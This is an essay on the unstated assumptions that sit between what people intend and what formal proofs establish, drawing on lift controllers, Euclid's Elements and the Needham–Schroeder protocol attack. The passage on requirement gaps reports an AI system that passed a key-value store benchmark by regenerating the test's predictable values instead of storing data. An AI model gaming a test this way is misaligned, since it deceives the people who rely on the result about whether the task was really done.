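# Unstated Assumptions Between What People Mean and What a Formal Guarantee Says

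## What a formal guarantee says and where an assumption can be missing

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property. Someone first describes the system and the property in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every step of the proof. Engineers use such proofs for cryptographic code, operating system kernels, communication protocols and blockchain contracts, and some researchers want to use them for AI systems. A formal guarantee depends on premises, and it doesn't apply where a premise is false.

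People write down the premises they expect to argue about and often leave out the ones everyone involved takes for granted. A background assumption is a premise of this kind, or an equally obvious part of what people want, that people rely on but the formal text does not contain. The problem is older than computers (Euclid's geometry relies on several such assumptions), and it can arise even when the proof has no mistakes.

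*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives a small example. Philipp had AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for machine-checked proof. One module handled the transport layer of SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. The proof tool generated 1,190 statements about this module and proved all of them. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet decrypted incorrectly.

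The two ends of an SSH connection compute their keys by hashing four items together. The published standard, RFC 4253, gives the order as K, H, X, session identifier, where K is the secret the two ends share, H is a hash of the handshake and X is a letter that marks the purpose of the key. The agent had written K, X, H, session identifier. Nothing in the handshake depends on that order, and two copies of the faulty program would still have been able to communicate, since both would have computed the same wrong keys. Nobody had used the prover to check that the keys were correct. The 1,190 proofs were sound, but they established only that the code never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a variable before it has a value.

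### Requirement, environment and specification

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a software engineering vocabulary for this in the 1990s. By Zave's account, they set out to apply formal methods to requirements, but found that they could not write meaningful specifications until they had cleared up some basic questions, such as what it means to refine a requirement.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, begins by dividing the machine from the environment. The machine is the computer together with the software that somebody is about to write for it. The environment is the part of the world where people will observe the machine's effects and judge them. For a lift controller it includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. Machine and environment touch only in shared phenomena, events and states that belong to both, such as the motor switching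 on or the signal from a sensor. On this basis Jackson separates three statements:

- A requirement, R, is a condition on the world that people want to hold once the system is in place. The lift should come when someone presses the button. R need not mention the machine at all.
- An environment assumption, E, is a statement about the world that people take as true whatever the machine does.
- A specification, S, is a condition on the machine's own inputs and outputs, and the builder must satisfy it.

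R and S express wishes, while E is a claim of fact about the environment as it will be once the machine is in use. E is therefore partly a forecast, and it may be false because the machine itself can change traffic patterns or people's habits.

Jackson writes the relation between the three as

E, S ⊢ R

The turnstile, ⊢, means that R follows from the statements on its left by logic alone. Jackson insists on this entailment rather than the implication E ∧ S ⇒ R, and the distinction is the most useful part of the formula for finding missing assumptions. An implication is a claim about the world, and it can be true for reasons that appear nowhere in E. Suppose the lifts in a building stop level with the floor only because of an unrecorded property of their brakes. R holds whenever E and S hold, so the implication is true, but nobody could derive R from E and S. The entailment holds only if E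 includes the brake property, because R must follow, in Jackson's words, "with no further knowledge of the environment".

In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls a derivation of this kind a satisfaction argument and adds that its premises must be consistent with one another. This condition is easy to forget, but without it the derivation proves nothing about R, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

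S has to stand on its own, so a programmer should be able to satisfy it by knowing the computer, without knowing anything about lifts. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this separation a great merit. In a passage that Jackson quotes in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Dijkstra described the specification as a "firewall" between the correctness problem, which is how to design an engine that meets the specification, and the pleasantness problem, which is whether such an engine is the one people would like to have. On that view, Philipp's prover did its whole job, and the swapped fields were someone else's responsibility. This is a fair division of labour, and it answers anyone who blames the proof. Jackson replies that software and the world it acts on are inseparable. The SSH case supports him at least to the extent that the separation is useful only if someone attends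 to the pleasantness problem. In that case, the same agent wrote the code and the specification, and a human reviewer was the only independent reader before testing.

### The lift, with numbers

Jackson's own example shows the formula at work. He lists these environment properties, among others:

- With the motor's polarity set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor switching on.
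- The car can travel only vertically in its shaft, from one floor to the next.
- The up-sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below that floor to 0.25 inch above it.
- When the motor switches off under a rising car, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The requirement is that the car rise to a given floor and stop there. Jackson sets no tolerance, but a quarter of an inch either way fits his figures. The specification covers only the motor and the sensor: set the polarity to "up", switch the motor on, and switch it off when the up-sensor at the target floor comes on.

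The car rises from below the floor. When it is 8.25 inches below the floor, the sensor comes on and the controller cuts the motor. The car then coasts 8 inches and halts at −8.25 + 8 = −0.25, a quarter of an inch below the floor, so R holds. R still holds if the car travels up to half an inch further while the controller reacts, because it then halts no higher than +0.25.

Suppose the brakes wear until the car coasts 11 inches. The sensor still comes on at the same point and the controller still cuts the motor at the same moment, as S specifies. But the car stops at −8.25 + 11 = +2.75 inches, leaving a step for passengers. A programmer who checks the controller against S will find nothing to fix, because S is still true. R is false because the statement in E about the brakes is no longer true.

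Jackson's list has another kind of gap, which his "among others" allows for. The sentence about the sensor specifies where it is on, but not whether it is off everywhere else. A sensor could come on 20 inches below the floor and stay on until 0.25 inch above it. Every listed property would be true of that lift, and the controller would satisfy S by cutting the motor 20 inches below the floor, but the car would stop 12 inches below the floor. Logicians call this a countermodel, a case in which every stated premise is true and the conclusion is false. Most readers of the example supply the missing half of the sentence without noticing.

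In some environments, no specification can satisfy the requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalise, but ordinary lifts have no sensor that distinguishes one passenger from another, so no program can meet it unless somebody changes the lift. Writing down E accurately reveals this problem before anyone writes code.

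### Where the assumption can be missing

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, lists four checks on whether a system meets its purpose: whether the program, on its particular computer, satisfies the specification S; whether S secures the requirements R, given the assumed environment properties E; whether the developers have found all the relevant requirements; and whether they have found all the relevant environment properties. A proof can settle whether S and E yield R and, to the extent that its model of the computer is accurate, whether the program satisfies S. It cannot show that the lists of requirements and properties are complete.

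In the lift example, E was false in one case and incomplete in another. Easterbrook gives the example of a door that opens with a password and is required to keep unauthorised people out. Meeting the specification satisfies that requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and don't share them. That may hold in an office, but in a care home where elderly residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same software still meets the specification and the door no longer keeps unauthorised people out. Van Lamsweerde cites a more serious case, the accident of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The accident may have come from an implicit assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. When a plane aquaplanes, it moves without its wheels turning. Assumptions can also go out of date, which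 *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) stresses when it applies the same formula to machine learning systems.

R can also be weaker than what people intend. *claimcheck* (2026) gives a minimal example. A programmer wants a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. It is a weak specification, meaning that it also accepts behaviour its author would reject. Where nobody has written R down separately from S, as in the sorting example and in Philipp's SSH module, a weak S and a weak R are the same defect.

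Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call these two places the requirement gap and the model gap. The requirement gap is the difference between what people intend and the requirement as written. It can result from omissions, ambiguity, conflicts between requirements, or people changing their minds. The model gap is the difference between the environment as modelled and the actual environment, so a false or incomplete E belongs here. Their letters clash with Jackson's because they use M for the model of the environment and E for the evaluator, meaning the test suite, reviewer or prover that accepts or rejects a program. They also define an evaluation gap, where the evaluator accepts a program that violates the written requirement under the model, typically because the tests missed a case. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but does not change the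 other two, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify that either of those is closed.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, points out that every model must ignore most of the world to be useful, so an omission is not a defect in itself. It matters when the thing left out determines whether R holds. For example, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal rely on a model in which vehicles contain plenty of it, so cyclists wait at red because their bicycles contain too little iron. The model also ignores the temperament of taxi drivers, but that omission is harmless.

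A designation is the informal rule for what a formal term in E, S or R refers to in the world. Jackson's example is the term Mother(x, y). If the rule is "x is the mother of y", a reader cannot tell whether adoptive mothers and stepmothers count, but "x is the genetic mother of y" settles most cases. In Jackson's reading, a missing designation contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. An indicator on the control panel was supposed to show that a valve was shut if and only if it was. It actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and it showed "shut" while the valve was open.

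Three Mile Island can also be described as a case of a false E, the assumption that the valve follows the current. The two descriptions are compatible, because if the engineers had written a designation for "shut" that referred to the valve itself, they would have had to state the link between current and valve separately in E, where somebody could have questioned it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a similar step for AI agents that spend money, where a payment recorded within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. "Payment" in the formal text refers to an entry in a record, while the account owner uses it to mean the money that leaves the account.

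Finally, the system that runs can differ from the one the proof describes. Philipp's proofs concern source code in SPARK, but the computer executes machine code produced by an unverified compiler. The proofs also don't cover the random numbers, which come from the operating system, or timing, and a program that computes the right answer can still leak a secret through how long it takes. A proof's trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for it to apply. Faults in this base do occur. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports a buffer overflow in the runtime of the proof language Lean, which a verified version of the compression library zlib ran on. Krentsel and colleagues count the step from source code to deployed behaviour as part of the model gap. It is useful to treat this step separately, because the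 people who can repair a compiler are seldom the people who know about runways or care homes.

### How the assumption went missing

The place of a missing assumption and its history are separate matters, and the same place can have quite different histories.

An assumption can be missing because nobody thought of it. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. The officers who assessed the threat judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith notes that nobody had proved the system correct, but argues that a proof would not have helped. The designers had not predicted lunar reflections, so a proof about their model would have succeeded without accounting for them.

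Other assumptions go unwritten because they seem too obvious. Krentsel and colleagues had an AI system speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database, and got a version that regenerated the test's predictable values instead of storing them. They had not written a requirement that the store keep what its clients supply. They remark that few people would think to write that, and "certainly we didn't!" In hindsight, it can be hard to tell an assumption that seemed too obvious to write from one that nobody considered. A rough test is whether the designers could have answered immediately if asked about it beforehand. Any of Krentsel's team would have said at once that the store must keep the values, but the designers at Thule would probably have had to work out what the radar would do at moonrise.

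An assumption may also be written down but missing from the formal text. The order of the SSH fields, for example, is specified in RFC 4253. Philipp's case and the key-value store are both requirement gaps, but comparing the formal text with the standard would have exposed the swapped fields. The store had no such document to compare against.

Readers can also overlook an assumption that is stated. Philipp states plainly that every protocol module in the collection has a proof of freedom from run-time errors, but none has a proof of protocol correctness or security. A reader who remembers only that the software is "formally verified", with 49,280 proof obligations discharged, may well believe that more was proved. Easterbrook observes that designers sometimes simplify a design by assuming a property they know people can violate, and record the assumption to show where the system is safe to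 use. Even if the password door came with such a note, a care home could overlook it and buy the door.

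## Euclid: facts read from the diagram

Euclid wrote the *Elements* around 300 BC, and for about two thousand years mathematicians treated it as the model of rigorous proof. It starts from definitions, five postulates about geometry (for instance, that one can draw a straight line between any two points) and five "common notions" about quantities in general (for instance, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other). Every proposition should follow from these and from earlier propositions, but the first one doesn't.

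### Two gaps in Proposition I.1

Proposition I.1, the first of Book I, constructs an equilateral triangle on a given segment AB:

1. Draw the circle with centre A that passes through B. Postulate 3 allows this.
2. Draw the circle with centre B that passes through A, again by Postulate 3.
3. Take a point C where the circles meet, and join it to A and B. Postulate 1 allows the joining.
4. AC = AB, because both are radii of the first circle, and BC = AB, because both are radii of the second.
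5. So AC = BC by the first common notion, and the triangle ABC is equilateral.

Step 3 assumes that the circles have a point in common, but no definition, postulate or common notion guarantees one. The reader takes C from the figure, where the circles cross above the segment.

The other gap is that Euclid never shows that C is off the line AB, and three points on one line don't form a triangle. He could have closed this gap with the premises he had. *Proof-checking Euclid* (Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk, 2018) gives the argument. If the three points were on one line, one would lie between the other two. Since all three distances are equal, a part would then equal the whole that contains it, which the fifth common notion rules out.

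Nothing on Euclid's list can close the first gap, and a countermodel proves it. Keep only those points of the plane whose coordinates are both rational, meaning fractions of whole numbers, and throw away the rest. Let A = (0, 0) and B = (1, 0). A point C on both circles must satisfy

x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 1/2, so y² = 3/4 and y = ±√3/2. Since √3 is not a fraction, neither (1/2, √3/2) nor its mirror image below the segment exists in this plane, so the circles pass through each other without sharing a point.

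Euclid's postulates all remain true in the rational plane. Two points still determine a line, and any segment can still be extended. There is still a circle with any given centre through any other given point, though the circle has fewer points. Lines that aren't parallel still meet, because finding their meeting point takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which always give fractions when applied to fractions. Removing points changes no length or angle, so right angles stay equal and the common notions hold. But I.1 is false there, so nobody could prove it from Euclid's premises. A more careful drawing wouldn't help either, because a drawing of the rational plane would look exactly like Euclid's figure. De Risi (2021), in *Gapless Lines and Gapless Proofs*, recalls a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Richard Dedekind that the senses cannot detect whether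 a line has all its points.

### What Pasch and Hilbert added

The usual repair is to add the circle–circle axiom: if one circle has a point inside a second circle and a point outside it, then some point lies on both. In the example, the circle around B passes through A, which is the centre of the other circle, and through (2, 0), which is outside it. So the axiom guarantees that C exists, and it rules out the rational plane. Beeson and colleagues find only two places in Book I that need it, I.1 and I.22, which constructs a triangle from three given lengths.

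De Risi traces awareness of the problem to 1532, although historians often credit nineteenth-century mathematicians with noticing it. That year Oronce Fine added an axiom about lines meeting circles in order to prove I.1, and John Wallis, Blaise Pascal and others later added similar ones. Ancient critics had examined the same proof and missed the problem. The Epicurean philosopher Zeno of Sidon objected that the lines AC and BC might merge before they reached C, but he did not ask whether the circles meet at all.

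In lectures published in 1882, Moritz Pasch also wrote down assumptions about order. Pasch's axiom states that a line entering a triangle through one side must leave it through another side or a corner. Euclid relies on this obvious fact (in I.21, for example), but his postulates don't cover which points lie between others. Pasch understood why such assumptions had gone unwritten, and remarked that an axiom about intersections becomes necessary when one tries to give the proof without the figure.

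David Hilbert built a whole system in this way in his book on the foundations of geometry (1899). He left "between" and "congruent" (equal in length or angle) undefined, an idea that goes back to Pasch, and a reader may use only what the axioms state about them. He included Pasch's axiom and added axioms of continuity, which rule out missing points. Alfred Tarski later produced a system with variables only for points and proved it complete.

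### Book I under a proof checker

Hilbert and Tarski proved Euclid's theorems by other routes, which left open how many of Euclid's own proofs were sound. Beeson and colleagues tried to answer this question for Book I. They chose axioms close to Euclid's, added the missing ones about betweenness and circles, followed Euclid's arguments wherever they could, and checked the resulting proofs with two established proof checkers, HOL Light and Coq. They also verified by computer that the axioms hold in the ordinary plane with real coordinates, so the axioms cannot contradict one another.

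Euclid's 48 propositions became 235 theorems. About seventy of the additions are what the team calls "Book Zero", basic facts about the order of points and the comparison of lengths and angles that have to come before I.1. Another hundred or so fill later gaps or state variants. One of them is that every square is a parallelogram, which Euclid uses without saying so when he proves Pythagoras's theorem (I.47).

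Most of the gaps consist of a fact that the figure shows and the text never proves:

- a point exists, such as the meeting point of two lines or circles;
- three points are not on one line;
- a point lies between two others;
- two points are distinct;
- two points are on the same side of a line, or on opposite sides.

Euclid's notation hides some of these assumptions. He names a circle by three points on it, and one of the three is often the intersection whose existence is in doubt.

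Some proofs needed more than an extra line. In I.9 Euclid bisects an angle with its corner at B. He marks off equal lengths BA and BC on its sides, constructs an equilateral triangle on AC, and joins its third corner, P, to B. If the angle is 60 degrees, the triangle ABC is already equilateral, and P may be B itself, which leaves no line to draw. The equilateral triangle on the other side of AC would work, but I.1 doesn't let Euclid choose the side. Even when P and B are distinct, Euclid doesn't show that the line BP runs inside the angle.

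This problem is worse because Euclid has no dimension axiom, so nothing in his premises confines the figures to one plane. In space, the points at distance AC from A form a sphere, and the sphere of the same radius around C meets it in a circle of candidates for the third corner, most of them outside the plane of the angle. Adding an axiom that puts everything in one plane would be the wrong repair, because Euclid's later books deal with solids. Beeson and colleagues instead replaced Euclid's proof of I.9. They first bisect a segment, using an argument that apparently nobody noticed before Gupta's 1965 thesis, and then use the midpoint to bisect the angle.

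In Proposition I.7, two triangles ABC and ABD share the base AB, with AC = AD and BC = BD. If C and D are on the same side of AB, they are the same point. Without the same-side condition, D could be the mirror image of C. Yet Euclid's proof never uses this condition, and could not have, because the *Elements* doesn't define "same side". If the written argument were enough, it would also prove the false version without the condition, so the proof must also rely on the figure. The repaired proof needs a perpendicular dropped to a line from a point off it, which Euclid constructs only in I.12. For reasons like this, the early propositions had to come in the order 1, 3, 15, 5, 4, 10, 12, 7, 6, 8, 9, 11.

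The second half of Book I has a different sort of omission. Euclid calls two figures "equal" when they have roughly the same area, but he never defines the word. Beeson and colleagues wrote axioms for cutting up equal figures and pasting them together, then noticed that these axioms would all be true if every figure were equal to every other. Pythagoras's theorem would then hold trivially. To rule this out, they had to add an axiom that a triangle is not equal to a piece cut from it.

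Despite these gaps, all 48 propositions are true. With a proper definition of "same side", they hold in space of any finite number of dimensions as well as in the plane. Jackson's distinction between implication and entailment applies here. The conclusions held in every plane that Euclid's readers had in mind, but they did not follow from his stated premises. Anyone who tested the theorems by measuring triangles would have found no error, which helps explain why the gaps lasted so long.

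### A false proof from a plausible figure

Assumptions read from a figure need to be written down because they can be false. The ones Euclid used were true, but a well-known false proof that every triangle is isosceles depends on one that isn't.

In a triangle ABC, draw the line that bisects the angle at A and the line that cuts BC in half at a right angle. Let them meet at P. (If they don't meet in a single point, AB = AC already.) From P, drop perpendiculars to the lines AB and AC, reaching them at F and G. The triangles APF and APG share the side AP and have equal angles, so AF = AG and PF = PG. Also PB = PC, because P is on the perpendicular bisector of BC. The right-angled triangles PFB and PGC therefore match, and FB = GC. Adding the pieces gives

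AB = AF + FB = AG + GC = AC.

Everything before the last line is correct. Suppose AB = 4 and AC = 6. Then AF = AG = 5 and FB = GC = 1, as the argument requires. But F lies on the extension of AB, one unit beyond B, so AB = 5 − 1 = 4, while G lies between A and C, so AC = 5 + 1 = 6. A rough sketch with P inside the triangle puts both F and G on the sides, which makes the addition look valid. The error is an unproved claim about betweenness, the same kind of claim that Euclid makes throughout Book I.

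### The case for Euclid's diagrams

Book I contains no false theorem like this one, and mathematicians across many centuries and cultures read, wrote and taught its proofs with little dispute. Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008), in *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, argue that the standard account of Euclid's gaps makes this record hard to understand. If the rules for using a figure had been missing, we would expect readers to have disagreed about which steps were valid.

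Their explanation starts from the philosopher Ken Manders's distinction between co-exact and exact properties. A co-exact property survives small distortions of the drawing, such as two lines crossing, a point lying between two others or one angle containing another. An exact property, such as the equality of two lengths, can be destroyed by the slightest distortion. Manders observed that Euclid takes only co-exact facts from the figure and always justifies exact ones in the text. In I.1, Euclid takes the crossing of the circles from the figure but proves in steps 4 and 5 that the sides are equal. Early manuscripts fit this account, since their scribes often drew a rectangle or even a square where the text is about any parallelogram, which would mislead a reader who took lengths or angles from the figure.

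Manders's distinction alone doesn't stop the isosceles proof, since "F is between A and B" is a co-exact claim. One also needs a rule for deciding which co-exact features of a drawing are general. Avigad and colleagues supply such rules in a formal system they call E (no relation to the environment assumptions E). In their system, the "diagram" is the list of co-exact facts that the construction guarantees, together with what follows directly from them by stated rules. For example, if c and d lie on opposite sides of the line through a and b, and the segment from c to d crosses that line at e, a proof in E may use the fact that e is between c and d. It may not use the claim that e is between a and b, even if the drawing shows it there, because c and d could have been placed so that it wasn't. The isosceles proof fails for the same reason, since the construction doesn't force F to lie between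 A and B.

One rule of E is that two circles intersect if each passes through a point inside the other. With this rule, Euclid's proof of I.1 works almost word for word, although it still needs a short separate proof that C is not on the line AB. E also accounts for why Euclid proves in III.2 that a chord lies inside its circle, which looks obvious. The diagram rules of E don't yield this fact directly, and the proof in E uses lengths, as Euclid's does. Avigad and colleagues also show that, leaving aside statements about area, a theorem is provable in E exactly when it is true in every plane whose coordinates include a square root for each nonnegative number. The rational plane is not one of these, because √3 is not rational.

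This is good evidence that Euclid used figures in a disciplined way. It is weaker evidence that nothing was missing, because the rule about circles serves the same purpose in I.1 as the circle–circle axiom, and E includes it only because someone wrote it down. Avigad and colleagues compiled their construction rules largely by noting what Euclid uses in the *Elements*, and they admit that they lack a principle for deciding which constructions count as obvious. Euclid also departs from the rules at times. Proposition I.35, on the areas of parallelograms, has three cases, and Euclid proves only one. In I.44 Euclid invokes the parallel postulate to show that two lines meet, but he omits this justification in I.42 and I.45, where it is also needed.

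The two groups even disagree about I.9. Beeson and colleagues call Euclid's proof fatally flawed, while Avigad and colleagues ask for only a few more words. Much of the disagreement is about whether the proof may assume that everything lies in a plane. The rules of E build in this assumption by giving each line exactly two sides, and they also let the geometer choose the equilateral triangle on the far side of the base. Beeson and colleagues allow neither the assumption nor the choice. The seriousness of the gap therefore depends on whether one grants Euclid an assumption that the *Elements* never states.

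A more radical defence is to reject the countermodel. De Risi points out that Greek geometers studied individual figures and thought of points as boundaries of extended things. They did not think of a circle as a set of points, some of which could be missing. Panza (2012) argues in *The twofold role of diagrams in Euclid's plane geometry* that Euclid's geometrical objects inherit some of their properties from the drawn diagrams that represent them. If so, the circles meet because the drawn circles meet, and the rational plane is not a countermodel because its objects are different from Euclid's.

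This defence is persuasive as history, and it explains why the assumption was left unstated. Euclid would surely have said at once that the circles meet, although De Risi thinks Euclid would never have thought to give continuity as the reason. But the defence leaves the premise in the practice of drawing, where a reader who has only the text can't find it. Panza agrees that Euclid's explicit stipulations don't justify the step.

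### An inconsistent set of diagram rules

Writing down the rules of a reliable practice can go wrong. Before E, John Mumma had developed a system called Eu, in which a diagram is an actual drawing on a grid of dots, with polygons standing for circles. Two drawings count as equivalent if they share their co-exact features, and a proof may replace one with the other. Miller (2011) proved in *On the Inconsistency of Mumma's Eu* that these rules lead to a contradiction.

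Miller takes two drawings of the same five labelled points that are equivalent by Mumma's definition, and extends the same segment in both. The extension meets the rest of the figure differently in each drawing, so the results are no longer equivalent. Eu treats the starting drawings as interchangeable, so both results hold of the same figure, and Miller derives from them that a certain length is less than itself. Mumma suggested a stricter definition of equivalence that also considers where extended lines would cross. Miller replied with another pair of drawings that are equivalent by the new definition but stop being equivalent after the next construction. Miller thinks the underlying problem is that a proof in Eu can't branch into cases when a construction has more than one possible outcome. Two other rules left out a condition their conclusions require, that one circle has a shorter radius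 than the other.

Miller's rival system requires the geometer to go through every possible arrangement. Avigad and colleagues object that the cases multiply until the proofs no longer resemble Euclid's. That dispute doesn't affect the contradiction in Eu. The contradiction doesn't carry over to E, which keeps only the facts a construction guarantees, allows proofs by cases and has been proved sound. But the contradiction does undermine the more general inference that because geometers agreed for centuries, a specialist who writes down their rules will get them right. The agreement is evidence only that the geometers followed reliable rules.

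### Formalizing Euclid with language models

*Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024) implemented System E in the proof language Lean. The paper's collection, LeanEuclid, contains all 48 propositions of Book I, formalized by hand, and was used to test whether language models could translate informal geometry into Lean. GPT-4 translated 18.9% of the theorem statements correctly, and GPT-4V, which also received the figures as input, translated 21.0%.

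LeanEuclid's way of handling the gaps has held up better than the scores. When a step needs a fact that Euclid took from the figure, an automatic solver tries to derive it from the rules of E. In I.1 the solver proves that the circles intersect, so the written formal proof can leave this out, as Euclid's does. The assumption is now explicit, but a reader has to look for it in the list of axioms. The solver also had to be trusted, because Lean could not fully check its results.

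By 2026 the translation itself was much less of an obstacle. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write Lean proofs for 92 propositions from Books I to III. They were concerned that Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement, whether or not it resembles the original. Proposition I.6, for example, states that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid argues by contradiction, but a Lean proof can establish this in one step by laying the triangle on its own mirror image. Such a proof shows that I.6 follows from the rules of E, but not whether Euclid's own argument works.

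Their system, Pistis, therefore splits Euclid's text into single assertions and gives each a formal counterpart, in the same order. Human experts check these counterparts, and the language model may add steps between them but not alter them. Before the model starts, a script can try to prove each assumption that Euclid's sentences rely on from what came earlier. Any assumption it cannot prove counts as a gap. Mao and colleagues marked 33 gaps of this kind and 17 others, along with two wrong cross-references in the modern English edition they worked from. One of these cites the proposition on bisecting an angle where the text bisects a line.

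These totals can't be compared with the additional theorems that Beeson and colleagues needed for Book I alone, because E already includes, as basic rules, much of what they had to prove. Mao and colleagues concede that how large an omission must be to count as a gap is a matter of judgement.

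## Protocol verification: participants and events left out of the model

A security proof for a communication protocol has to hold for every sequence of events that its model allows, including the attacker's actions. If the model leaves out a participant or an event, the proof doesn't cover attacks that depend on it.

A cryptographic protocol is a sequence of messages, usually short and fixed, that two parties exchange to set up secure communication over a network that other people can tamper with. Paulson's *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* explains the idea with electronic car keys. The first key fobs sent a secret code, which a thief could record and play back later. With a safer fob, the car sends a challenge, which is a random number encrypted with a key the two share, and unlocks only if the fob sends the number back. The random number is a nonce, a number that one party generates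 for a single run and nobody can guess. The car picks a new nonce each time, so a recording of an earlier answer won't open it.

A threat model lists what an attacker can do and is part of the environment assumptions E. The usual one today is the Dolev–Yao model, in which the attacker controls the whole network and can copy, redirect, delete and invent messages. The attacker is also an ordinary member of the network, with its own name and keys, but cannot guess nonces or break encryption. Because this attacker can delete every message, nobody can prove that a protocol finishes, only that nothing goes wrong as far as it runs.

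### Needham–Schroeder with a dishonest member

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, published several protocols by which two computers can confirm each other's identity. The best known uses public-key encryption, in which everyone has a public key and a matching secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with B's public key, Kb, but only B can decrypt it. The full protocol has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a server, and the other three do the main work:

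1. A → B: {Na, A}Kb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. A → B: {Nb}Kb

The braces enclose what the sender encrypts, and the key follows them. Na and Nb are nonces chosen by A and B. Only B can read the first message, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B is there. Only A can read the second message, so when Nb comes back, B concludes that A is there.

The protocol stood for 17 years before anyone broke it. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, describes an attack that interleaves two runs and breaks no encryption. A starts a run with I, a member of the network who happens to be dishonest, and I uses it to pose as A in a second run with B:

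1. A → I: {Na, A}Ki. A contacts I in good faith.
2. I → B: {Na, A}Kb. I decrypts the message, encrypts it again for B, and sends it under A's name.
3. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka. B replies to A. I intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. I → A: {Na, Nb}Ka. I passes the reply on unchanged, as if I had written it.
5. A → I: {Nb}Ki. A finds Na, as expected, and returns the other nonce to I.
6. I → B: {Nb}Kb. I sends Nb to B and completes the second run.

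The intruder couldn't decrypt B's reply, so it got A to do it. B now believes that A has opened a session with B, though A never tried to.

The harm from Lowe's attack depends on how the parties protect the conversation that follows. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so Needham and Schroeder wanted extra protection for these later messages and offered two options. In the first, A also encrypts each message with A's secret key, which works as a signature, so the intruder can pass on to B only what A wrote. In the second, the parties number their messages from a secret starting point, for which Needham and Schroeder suggested the nonces. They reasoned that an intruder could not know where the numbering began, but in Lowe's attack the intruder knows both nonces and can write to B as A for as long as the session lasts.

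Lowe's repair adds one name to the second message:

2′. B → A: {Na, Nb, B}Ka

B now writes its own name next to the nonces, and the intruder I can't change it because only A can open the message. When I passes the message on, A expects to find the name I, finds B instead, and stops. Without the name, A had to assume that whoever returned Na had also written the rest of the message. Needham and Schroeder explain that the server's reply to A in their shared-key protocol must name the intended recipient, or an intruder could connect A to someone else. They didn't apply the same reasoning to B's reply in the public-key protocol.

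Lowe used FDR, a model checker, which searches all possible behaviour of a finite model for a violation of a stated property. The model had one initiator, one responder and an intruder, and the property was that B completes a run with A only if A has started one with B. After Lowe added the name, FDR found no attack on this small system, and Lowe proved by hand that an attack on any larger system would imply an attack on the small one. The original attack depends on Lowe's modelling assumption that the intruder is a user of the network, so other users may start runs with it. If the intruder had been an outsider who could only tamper with other people's messages, step 1 could not have happened.

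### Why BAN logic missed the attack

*A Logic of Authentication* had earlier analysed the Needham–Schroeder protocol without revealing the problem. It used BAN logic, developed by Burrows, Abadi and Needham, which tracks what each party is entitled to believe as messages arrive. An analyst translates each message into statements such as "B said X" or "X is fresh", lists the starting assumptions about keys, nonces and trust, and applies fixed rules. The analysis concluded that A and B each have good reason to believe that the other is taking part and that the nonces are known only to the two of them.

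One of the logic's rules shows why the attack doesn't appear. If A believes that Y is a secret shared with someone, and sees X combined with Y, then A may conclude that this other person once said X. In Lowe's attack, A shares Na with the intruder I and receives Nb together with Na, so A concludes by the rule that Nb came from I. But B wrote the message, using the Na that I had passed on. The rule is sound only if people who share a secret keep it. The logic also assumes that participants believe what they say when they say it, but a dishonest participant may not.

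Burrows and colleagues were open about this in their introduction. They allow for hostile intruders but make "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal" (a principal is a participant). They also exclude the unauthorised release of secrets, and A unknowingly releases one in step 5. Lowe calls the earlier proof incorrect. That is fair if the claim was that the protocol is safe for everyone on a network, but the proof supports a weaker claim about trustworthy participants. Still, a reader couldn't have learned every premise from the introduction, because several of the logic's assumptions are implicit or only informally described, as Bleeker and Meertens point out in *A semantics for BAN logic*.

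### Needham's reply

Paulson, who knew Needham, recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by Lowe's result, as were other senior security researchers. In the 1978 paper, the intruder controls every communication path but has no identity on the network, and the services are for "principals that choose to communicate securely". On this reading, I is not such a principal, and the attack is impossible under the paper's threat model. Paulson concludes that the protocol is correct by its design criteria, and that almost nobody noticed the assumptions stated in the paper. In Jackson's terms, the critics had replaced E and then found that R no longer followed.

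This defence mostly answers the charge of error, but it needs the sentence about principals to be clearer than it is. In the next sentence, Needham and Schroeder set aside the problems of forcing all communication to be secure and of stopping particular principals from communicating. They seem to be contrasting people who want encryption with people who have it imposed on them. A cheat who registers a key and follows the message format has, in a sense, chosen to communicate securely.

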